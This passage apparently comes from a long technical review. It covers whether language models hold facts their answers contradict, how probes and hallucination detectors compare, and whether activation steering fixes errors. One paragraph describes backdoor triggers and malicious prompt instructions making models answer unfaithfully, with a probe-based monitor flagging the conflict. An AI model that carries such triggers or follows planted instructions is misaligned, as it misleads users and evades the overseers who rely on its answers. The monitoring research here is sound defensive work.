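Qwen3-0.6B's problem on the logic task is mostly miscalibration, but a small part of its knowledge is hidden, since the probe beats the logit margin by 0.076. At 8 billion parameters, that advantage shrinks to 0.008. The researchers conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the logits.

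Their second task supports a more cautious conclusion. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither found much. The researchers treat the information as absent, but "undetected", which they also use, is safer. With only two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin's advantage over guessing was less than half the probe's.

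Some failures fit none of the three descriptions. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for supported conclusions and "A" for the rest, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse, which no change of threshold can fix.

Every question in the logic task has the same two possible answers, YES and NO, so one correction can work for all of them. When the choice is between two scientists, different pairs of names may need different corrections. In the made-up Fermi example, "Albert" has a logit of 15 and "Enrico" has 14. Suppose that with the wording "did indeed formulate", the logits were 17 and 13. The word "not" would then have reduced the gap from 4 points to 1, so the logits would contain information about the constraint even though "Albert" has the higher logit both times. Subtracting 2 points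 from "Albert" would give the right answer to both versions, but there is no reason to expect the same correction to work for Witten or Doudna.

A bad threshold could also make a model fail a check question, which might be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes answered "no" about both scientists in a pair. If its margin for "yes" was higher for the scientist who fits the description, its logits distinguished the two scientists and only the threshold was wrong. Hu and colleagues would still count that pair as one where the model lacked a fact.

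### Controls for a claim of hidden knowledge

An accurate probe has several possible explanations besides hidden knowledge. Researchers can test the main ones with five controls.

A probe for TrapQA should be tested only on *held-out entities*, meaning scientists who don't appear in its training prompts. If Einstein appears there, the probe may learn to connect his name with a label. Gekhman and colleagues removed every test question from the training set. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that no one who was the subject of a question in one set was an answer in the other, because learning that B is A's spouse also reveals that A is B's spouse. The filters they describe still allow the same manufacturer or record label to be an answer in both sets.

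*A baseline on the answer text* shows how much someone could predict without the model's activations. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and gave the model only the conclusion, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Much of the high score on the logic task therefore came from conclusions that looked implausible on their own, especially negated ones. The premises mattered far more when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles exchanged, raising the score from 0.592 to 0.915.

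This baseline matters even more when the model writes its own answer. In another experiment by the same researchers, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether it was correct at least as well as a probe on the activations. For the 4-billion-parameter model under the stricter grading, the features scored 0.947 and the probe scored 0.818.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could predict a model's correctness better from its own activations than from those of another model that had read the same question. The model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, mainly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. A probe that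 predicts correctness may therefore mostly be detecting which questions are hard.

*A logit baseline* should receive the same training as the probe and use more than the chosen answer's score. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked image-processing models questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. A linear probe on the highest logits for the one-word answer could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question never mentioned. The logits for "yes" and "no" alone contained much less of this information, so a margin between two answers can understate what the full set of logits contains. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely beat a simple logit-based score.

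*Counterfactual queries* change the one detail that should reverse the reading and keep everything else the same. The eight queries about one list in *Legible Failures* are a good example to follow. For the Fermi question, researchers could replace "did not formulate" with "did indeed formulate" and check whether the reading changes from "Einstein excluded" to "Fermi excluded". They could also swap the order of the names, which should not affect the reading. A probe that still reads "Einstein excluded" after the first change is responding to Einstein's name or the topic rather than the constraint.

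Researchers also have to check that *the probe did not learn the fact from its own labels*. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word a random label and trained the probe to predict it. The model's activations contain nothing about these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

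selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task of identifying parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have memorized nearly all of the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same test to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, shuffling the labels within each position of the text so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the position alone.

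Even a selective probe can learn a rule that the model does not use. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to sort requests into eight classes, according to whether they need outside information, need a calculation or change something. The probes were right on 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests, and the models did substantially worse when asked to classify the same requests in words. But the classes follow the researchers' own rules, such as the rule that "find a hotel" changes nothing, even if the person intends to book a room. The probes learned these rules from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had a prompt with four examples. Part of the gap may therefore come from knowledge that the probes gained in training and the models never had.

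A probe for the Fermi question could go wrong in the same way. If training prompts about someone who didn't write the theory of relativity are always labeled "Einstein excluded", the probe can learn from the labels that Einstein wrote it. It would then give the right reading even for a model that never learned this. *Legible Failures* avoids this problem by using new pairs in each prompt, so the training labels can't reveal the answers to the test prompts. For facts that a model learned in training, the closest equivalent is to test the probe on constraints, such as an award or a discovery, that never appeared in its own training examples.

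## Can a probe flag an answer that contradicts the model's own representations?

If a probe decodes "Einstein excluded" from the activations while the model writes "Einstein", the mismatch could be used to flag the answer. A *contradiction detector* does this by decoding the relevant fact, for instance which scientist the description rules out, and comparing it with the model's output. Most published detectors are instead *correctness probes*, which researchers train on the activations from a large set of answers labeled right or wrong. A correctness probe estimates the chance that an answer is wrong but doesn't indicate what the right answer would be.

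A correctness probe works only if activations differ systematically between right and wrong answers. A contradiction detector can work without such a difference if the distinguishing fact is decodable, but it needs a separate decoder for every kind of fact it checks. For example, a decoder for who formulated special relativity can't check an answer about where a chemist studied.

### Wrong answers produced by ordinary recall

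Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something it learned about an entity, and show much less about whether the recalled answer is true.

In the paper's illustration, a model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago and gives Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. The same association can help the model answer other questions about him correctly. (The paper's example is that he studied in Chicago, but he taught law there and studied elsewhere.) A model that knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston has no such association and might guess that she comes from Portland. The paper calls the Obama error an *associated hallucination* and the Johnston error an *unassociated hallucination*.

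To sort real errors, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They then ran the prompts again while blocking attention to the person's name, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If p is the original distribution, q the one with the name blocked and m their average, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

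JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all tokens. The result is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and it grows as the two distributions differ more. An error counts as an associated hallucination if its score is above the average score for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so associated hallucinations made up 16% of its errors.

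That threshold is strict. Many correct answers must fall below their own average, so some errors just under the threshold probably also come from real associations.

Associated hallucinations were more common for well-known people. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors about them.

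Inside the model, associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers. In the middle layers, about as much information flowed from the name to the final position in both cases. By layer 25, the final vectors for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both groups, compared with 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. A plausible reason for the higher similarity is that the final vector for an unassociated hallucination contains little about the person and mostly reflects the wording of the sentence. Unassociated hallucinations therefore form their own cluster, while associated ones are scattered among the correct answers.

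Some of this resemblance comes from the selection method, because the researchers selected associated hallucinations for depending heavily on the name, as correct answers do. They acknowledge this for attention but treat their tests on other parts of the model as independent support. Those tests are only partly independent, because they also measure how much the output depends on particular vectors.

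The detection results are more informative, because the sorting rule would not stop a separate signal of truth from showing up in the activations. The researchers trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each. These are the AUROC scores for Llama:

| What the detector uses | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
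| Attention from the final position to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Neither the answer's probability nor the person's popularity detected associated hallucinations better than guessing. The best probe scored 0.69, so the activations contain some information about whether a recalled answer is right, but too little to flag wrong answers reliably. On Mistral, the scores for associated hallucinations ranged from 0.46 to 0.63. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed scored 0.62 on Llama's associated hallucinations and 0.84 on its unassociated ones.

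Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama to refuse questions it had answered with unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers. That copy refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations. A second copy, trained in the same way on associated hallucinations, refused only 33% of new questions that had produced those. The first copy also did not separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. It refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those Llama had answered correctly.

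Most conflations probably belong to this harder class, associated hallucinations. A model that answers "Einstein" to a description mentioning special relativity is using a real association, and Einstein is one of the most familiar names in physics. The candidates in Scientist QA all have Wikipedia pages, and associated hallucinations are most common in answers about people whose pages have many readers.

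However, Cheang and colleagues did not label conflations, which only partly overlap with associated hallucinations. A wrong date of birth can be an associated hallucination without involving a second person, and a model can also confuse two people by guessing. Their masking test could settle the matter for TrapQA if researchers blocked attention to the description instead of the name, since a model can hardly choose a name that it can't attend to. If the logit gap between the two names then moved sharply, the wrong choice depended on an association with the description.

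### Detectors on Scientist QA

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a correctness probe that does reasonably well on ordinary benchmarks. The probe scores each layer to estimate whether attention or the MLP sublayer contributed more to the change in a token's vector. The score compares two distributions over the tokens in the text, one for how strongly the current position attends to each token and the other for how far the layer's update points towards each token's vector. If they match, the layer mostly moved information around within the text, whereas a mismatch means the MLP sublayer probably supplied more of the update. A small neural network then combines the scores from all layers into one prediction.

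On Llama 3 8B, this method reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80 on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading comprehension and multi-step questions. When Hu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B's answers on Scientist QA, the AUROC was only 0.569.

They tested several other detectors on the same answers. SAPLMA and a method modelled on work by Aizierjiang Aiersilan also read activations. SelfCheckGPT, SeSE and semantic entropy estimate how uncertain the model is. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across those groups. MiniCheck is a separate model that checks a claim against a text. Here it received the scientists' full profiles after Llama had answered, and one version contrasted the two candidates.

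| Detector | Information used | All questions | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | activations | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Aiersilan's method | activations | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| ICR Probe | activations | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| SelfCheckGPT | uncertainty | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| SeSE | uncertainty | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| Semantic entropy | uncertainty | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
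| MiniCheck, contrastive | profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

The last column covers only questions for which the model had both relevant facts available, which are the cases that matter most here. No detector without the profiles scored above 0.73 on these questions.

The low scores fit the idea that these errors come from ordinary recall. If the model retrieves "Einstein" in much the same way whether it is right or wrong, the balance between attention and MLP sublayers should look similar in both cases. SAPLMA also did worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, where it scored 0.71 to 0.77. But those tests used different questions and a different model version, so conflation alone may not explain the drop.

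MiniCheck was given the answers, and Hu and colleagues warn against comparing its scores directly with others. The scores do show that a program can easily detect these errors if it can compare the description with facts about both people. A contradiction detector would attempt the same comparison using facts decoded from the model's activations instead of written profiles, so decoding errors would limit its accuracy.

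Stated confidence may be a better warning of errors in frontier models than in an 8-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's confidence at low thinking averaged 97 out of 100 when it chose the right scientist and 76 when it chose the wrong one. For GPT-5.2 at high thinking, the averages were 91 and 81. But averages don't show how much the scores for right and wrong answers overlap, and outside researchers can't test probes on these models because their activations aren't public.

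### Confident errors about known facts

An alarm triggered by low confidence would catch conflations if models were unsure whenever they contradicted a fact they could state. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are unsure in such cases.

*HACK* tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on questions from two general-knowledge benchmarks, asking each question six times. A question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly all six times. When the models answered the known questions again under different prompts, between 4% and 14% of their answers were wrong.

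Some prompts encouraged mistakes, for instance by describing a weak student who only needed to pass a test. But errors also appeared under harmless instructions. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. These examples look like conflations, but the percentages include every answer that didn't match the expected one. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of the original test's three, which may explain some of the changes.

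The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, benchmark and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions fell on the confident side of that threshold. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives a similar range, 10% to 40%.

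Some errors will cross any threshold if the two groups overlap at all, so these percentages alone could reflect noise. The stronger evidence is that the same questions kept producing confident errors. With Llama on one benchmark, the confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 26% on average, compared with 5% for equally sized random samples of its errors.

Errors were harder to detect from token probability in models trained to follow instructions. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Simhi and colleagues found comparable certainty in Gemma 2 at 9 and 27 billion parameters, so a moderate increase in size didn't help.

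*HACK* also compares ways of withholding wrong answers. Methods based on certainty did well overall but much worse on confident errors, which was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected those errors for their high certainty. A linear probe on layer 15, however, did almost as well on confident errors as on others, and raising the share of confident errors in its training data to 65% improved its results on them. Probes trained on errors from one prompt style also worked on errors from the others, with less than a 5% loss.

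Correctness probes did better here than in Cheang and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Simhi and colleagues included only questions that the model could answer. Cheang and colleagues didn't check for this, so some of their associated hallucinations may come from models that never learned the right answer. The activations would then contain no correct alternative to detect. Results on Scientist QA support this explanation only slightly. When the test was limited to questions with known facts, Aiersilan's method improved by 0.084, but the other two activation-based methods barely changed.

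### Comparing a decoded fact with the output

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt developed *propositional probes*, an early basis for contradiction detectors that converts activations into simple logical statements. If a text says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, one set of probes identifies the names and occupations at their tokens. The method then compares the binding information at those tokens to match each person with a job and produces statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

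The probes, trained on simple template sentences, still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. When a malicious instruction in the prompt, a hidden trigger planted during training, or gender bias made a model answer unfaithfully, the decoded statements stayed closer to the text than the model's answers did. A monitor could therefore compare the two and flag any conflict. But the method relies on the tags that bind names to attributes within a prompt, so it doesn't directly cover facts learned in training.

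Ravulapalli and colleagues turned such a comparison into a score, using the task in which each entity in a list has its own obligation. Their *signed disagreement score* is:

c = (the probe's confidence) × (+1 if its reading matches the model's answer, −1 if it doesn't)

Suppose the list pairs "lamp" with "move", and the probe reads "move" with a confidence of 0.9. If the model also answers "move", c is 0.9. If the model answers "paint", c is −0.9, a strong sign of an error. If the probe's confidence were only 0.3, the same disagreement would give −0.3, a weaker sign.

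The probe can be just as confident about "move" whether the model answers correctly or not, so its confidence alone reveals little about the model's answer. Across 16 models, that confidence beat the model's own by an average of only 0.003 AUROC, which is indistinguishable from zero. The signed score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126).

The probe also beat self-consistency, which measures how often the model's most common answer appears in 16 samples, by 0.065. But it beat predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, by only 0.025 on average, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078. Computing entropy requires neither activations nor labelled examples, so the case for using the probe as an alarm is weaker than the comparison with confidence suggests. The result also fits the argument that logits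 can contain much of the information a probe reads.

The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors | Gain over confidence | Gain over entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 65% | +0.209 | +0.205 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64% | +0.269 | +0.183 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | +0.086 | +0.014 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 14% | −0.048 | −0.117 |
| Pythia-410M | 8% | −0.053 | −0.133 |

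The score helped most when the probe could decode the right obligation despite the model's error. When the probe decoded the obligation poorly, its output often conflicted with correct answers too, which caused false alarms. Researchers would need to check how well the decoder works on their model before relying on such a detector.

The detector also worked after some changes to the task. On six models, the researchers kept the probe fixed and introduced new words, different filler text or a different amount of filler. The score still beat the model's confidence in every case, by 0.100 on average. When they combined two changes, the score did worse than confidence on one of the six models, OLMoE-1B-7B. They compared the score only with confidence in these tests, so the results don't show whether it would also beat entropy.

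A contradiction detector for Scientist QA would have to decode which candidate the constraint excludes, even for kinds of constraint absent from its training examples. Researchers could then compare its AUROC on the same answers with those of the detectors in Hu and colleagues' table. So far, the evidence for contradiction detectors comes from tests on facts given in the prompt.

### A probe can detect a problem without predicting the answer

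Decoding something related to an error may not be enough to flag an answer that contradicts the model's own representations. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models with 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems. In some, they replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. A probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. It also detected types of error missing from its training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.91.

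The same probe did no better than guessing at predicting which altered problems the model would get wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). It detected the bad number equally well whether or not that number changed the answer.

The activations may still have contained signs of the coming failure. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect the altered number and then reused its score to predict failures, so a probe trained on the failures themselves might do better. The AUROC estimates are also imprecise because the models solved at most 31% of the unaltered problems, which left few correct answers that the altered number could make wrong.

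The experiment still points to a likely mistake in designing a conflation detector, which is to rely on a probe that shows only that the prompt excludes one of the candidates. For the Fermi prompt, such a probe gives the same reading whether the model answers "Fermi" or "Einstein", so the reading alone can't identify the error. The detector has to decode which candidate the prompt excludes and compare that name with the answer.

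### Long answers and outside observers

The tests so far use short answers, but chat models often write several paragraphs. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They labelled the training text using web searches. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, their method reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

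The method transferred well. Labelled text from one model was enough to train detectors for others, and detectors trained only on entities could also identify wrong answers to mathematical problems. Transfer to conflations is less certain because the training focused on invented details. A conflation usually attaches a real person, date or award to the wrong entity, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are harder to detect. Scoring invented details and misplaced real ones separately would show how large the difference is.

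Another approach probes the activations of a separate model instead of the one that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had an *observer* model read source passages, a question and another model's finished answer. A linear probe on the observer's activations then estimated whether the answer contained anything the passages didn't support. The probe scored 0.879 to 0.894 with observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

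One probe worked for answers from six different models, and leaving a model out of the training data lowered its score by only about 0.02. The method can therefore check models whose activations are private, unlike detectors that read the answering model's own activations. However, it needs a reliable text to check against.

When the researchers asked the observers whether the answers were supported, the scores were only 0.418 to 0.728. However, only the probe had learned from labelled answers (15,090 of them).

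MiniCheck scored only 0.663 on the same answers, compared with 0.987 on Scientist QA. The profiles in Scientist QA are short lists of attributes, and MiniCheck has to judge between just two people. Its score there is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect conflations in ordinary documents.

### How many flags would be right?

A detector's AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the share of its flags that are correct does. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which are conflations, and a detector catches 80% of the conflations but wrongly flags 10% of the other answers. The detector flags 40 conflations and 95 other answers, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct. It also misses 10 conflations.

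If 240 of the 1,000 answers were conflations, close to the error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low thinking on Scientist QA, the same detector would flag 192 conflations and 76 other answers, so about 72% of its flags would be right. A test set with many errors can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it would be in practice.

Rathmayr and colleagues observed a large drop of this kind. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are right (precision) with the share of errors caught (recall). The detector in the example has an F1 of 0.43. Their best probe scored 0.763 on the full set of answers, 35% of which contained unsupported material. For the two models that made such errors in about 10% of their answers, F1 fell to about 0.40. If precision and recall were both 0.763 on the full set, the lower error rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.53, so those models'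 errors were probably also harder to detect.

The next table applies published detection rates to the same 1,000 answers, again assuming that 50 contain the relevant kind of error. The two middle rows use one of the thresholds that Cheang and colleagues tested. The last row uses only the check questions from Scientist QA, with no probe.

| Detector | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
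|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40 of 50 | 95 | 30% |
| Cheang and colleagues, unassociated hallucinations | 43 of 50 | 71 | 38% |
| Cheang and colleagues, associated hallucinations | 30 of 50 | 305 | 9% |
| Comparison with check questions, Claude at low thinking | 30 of 50 | 7 | 81% |

For associated hallucinations, 9% is hardly better than the 5% expected from flagging answers at random. Even for unassociated hallucinations, most flags would be false alarms.

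The rates in the last row come from Hu and colleagues' published counts. Suppose a program compared Claude's choice of scientist with its answers to the two check questions. If Claude answers that Einstein received the Nobel Prize and Witten did not, a description of someone who never received it must refer to Witten, so the program flags the answer "Einstein". If Claude gives the same answer about both men, the program has no basis for a flag. This rule would have flagged the 424 errors Claude made when it answered both check questions correctly (61% of its errors), along with 16 of its correct answers (0.7%).

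The rule would have wrongly flagged at most 1.6% of correct answers in any of the eight settings. It works because it compares the model's separate answers about each person, and it needs no access to activations. But the researchers had already identified the one fact that decides each Scientist QA question. In ordinary use, a person or another program would first have to work out which fact to ask about, and checking each answer would require two more queries.

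## Can the stored fact be made to change the answer?

A detector can show that an answer is probably wrong, but correcting it requires giving the right candidate the highest logit. If a probe can decode the distinguishing fact, researchers can try to strengthen that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues tried this on their binding task, using prompts with six entities, an obligation for each, and 256 tokens of code-like filler. For each obligation, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of the training prompts where that obligation was the right answer. When the probe disagreed with the model, they steered from one average towards the other:

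h′ = h + 0.5 × ‖h‖ × (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖

Here h is the vector at the last token and ‖h‖ is its length. The two μ vectors are the averages for the obligation the probe decoded and the one the model gave. The added vector is half as long as h. If the model answers "paint" and the probe reads "move", the method pushes h away from the average for "paint" and towards the average for "move". If the answer and the probe's reading agree, the method changes nothing. It doesn't need the right answer to the prompt it is correcting, although the probe and the averages come from labelled prompts.

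Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0):

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Errors repaired with the right answer as target | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 94% | 7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 88% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 96% | 11% |
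| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 54% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 94% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 100% | 6% |

Random vectors of the same length repaired only 2% to 18% of errors, so the repairs depend on the vector's direction. The fifth column shows the share of errors that steering at the chosen layer could repair with a perfect probe. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, that share is 94%, compared with 31% using the actual probe, so the probe's misreadings are the main limit. Those misreadings also cause steering to turn some correct answers into wrong ones. For DeepSeek-Coder, steering toward the right target still repaired only 18% of errors, so a better probe would hardly help at that layer. Making the vector four times as long raised accuracy by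 at most about 3 more points in any model.

The success of steering also depends on the layer. A second implementation fixed the site in advance, and steering there repaired 25% to 59% of errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four small models from other families. Using the right answer as the target repaired only 13% to 38% in those four.

The steering experiment is more useful as causal evidence than as a way to get better answers, since a program could print the probe's reading without any steering. The experiment leaves the original errors largely unexplained, but the researchers ruled out one explanation, that later layers stop responding to the binding direction when the model makes a mistake. They found that the output was just as sensitive to that direction on errors as on correct answers.

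### Steering that failed

*Interpretability without actionability* reports much worse results on a medical task. Models read 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and had to recommend what to do. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model identified only 45.1% of the hazards in its answers.

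The paper subtracts the share of hazards the model caught, 45.1%, from the probe's AUROC and reports a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. But AUROC measures ranking across all the cases, while the 45.1% leaves out the harmless ones, 84.4% of which the model judged correctly. The gap in accuracy is 26 points, since the probe was right on 96% of cases and the model on 70%. The scoring program also missed some warnings because it searched for fixed phrases such as "call your doctor". An improved version raised the measured share of hazards caught to 72.9%.

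The probe's score may overstate what the model had stored. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Sorting the cases by source alone would therefore classify 80% of them correctly. The probe already had an AUROC of about 96% at the first layer, which suggests that wording and style helped the probe.

The paper tested several interventions, some of them on Steerling-8B, a model with a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts that researchers can adjust:

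| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| "Missed to caught" vector at layer 22, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| "Missed to caught" vector at layer 23, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Adjusting autoencoder features had no effect, which the paper attributes to later layers compensating. A fault in the setup would produce the same result, so the test needed a case where the method was known to work.

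The last two rows use the difference between Qwen's average activations on hazards it caught and hazards it missed. They show the best results, which came at high strengths. At a strength of 1, neither vector gave any net gain. At a strength of 5, a random vector at layer 23 corrected 3 missed hazards but made Qwen miss 9 it had caught, so the chosen direction probably had a real effect. However, a vector that made Qwen more likely to flag any case as hazardous would also catch more hazards, so false alarms on harmless cases matter too.

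*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) did include a positive control. The experiment used medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger group.

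Liu then steered the model in 29 ways, varying the vector, layer and strength, and tested the main configurations on 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy. The vectors were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of answers in three configurations that Liu examined more closely. The same code also changed whether the model refused requests. Across individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002.

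This probe was only slightly better than its baseline, which could explain the lack of correlation. But steering can also fail with a much better probe. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to solve arithmetic puzzles. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether it was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Yet steering did not consistently improve the answers, even along directions optimized to make correct answers more likely. In the main test of attention heads, no setting fixed more than 5 of 256 problems.

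*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with seven ways of choosing the direction, although its evaluations were small.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the vectors had different kinds of target. In the binding task, each vector points from a particular wrong answer to a particular alternative. Liu mostly used general vectors that point from failed to successful reasoning. Such a vector doesn't specify an answer, and the correct answer may be option A for one question and option C for the next. Likewise, a general "correctness" vector would have to favour Fermi in one prompt and Einstein in another. Ravulapalli and colleagues list the specific target among the differences between their experiment and the failed ones, but nobody has tested whether it accounts for the results.

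The best direction for reading a fact may also be a poor direction for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions given by:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without some property, Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, while a very large λ just gives Δμ.

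Suppose two numbers in the activations both rise with the length of the prompt, but only the first also rises when the prompt excludes Einstein. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of length. But steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with Einstein and may affect something else. Steering along the plain difference changes only the first number.

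Sadeghi and Becker measured this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, comparing directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. Steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the plain difference did. For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference.

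*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found an even larger mismatch in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The direction for detecting a problem and the direction for changing the output had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.20. Steering along the detection direction increased invented answers, because a mechanism that copies the prominent entity's name dominated the output. Rotating the steering vector 15 degrees towards the direction for changing the output raised refusals on one test from 13% to 60%. If a vector for "Einstein excluded" also contained much of the representation of "Einstein", strengthening that vector could make the wrong name more likely.

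*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) also distinguishes what a model represents internally from what it states in its output, in this case for maths problems that have no solution. Steering the model to decline more unsolvable problems also made it decline more solvable ones.

A third possibility is that the decoded information shares directions with computation that the model needs. When Liu removed the error direction, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Only 12% of the error direction was specific to this kind of error, and the rest overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers. The same method could steer refusal, whose direction was 99.9% specific. Two examples can't establish a rule, and Liu notes that the error direction may be part of correct reasoning. A small non-linear network trained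 to adjust the activations did a little better than steering, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong.

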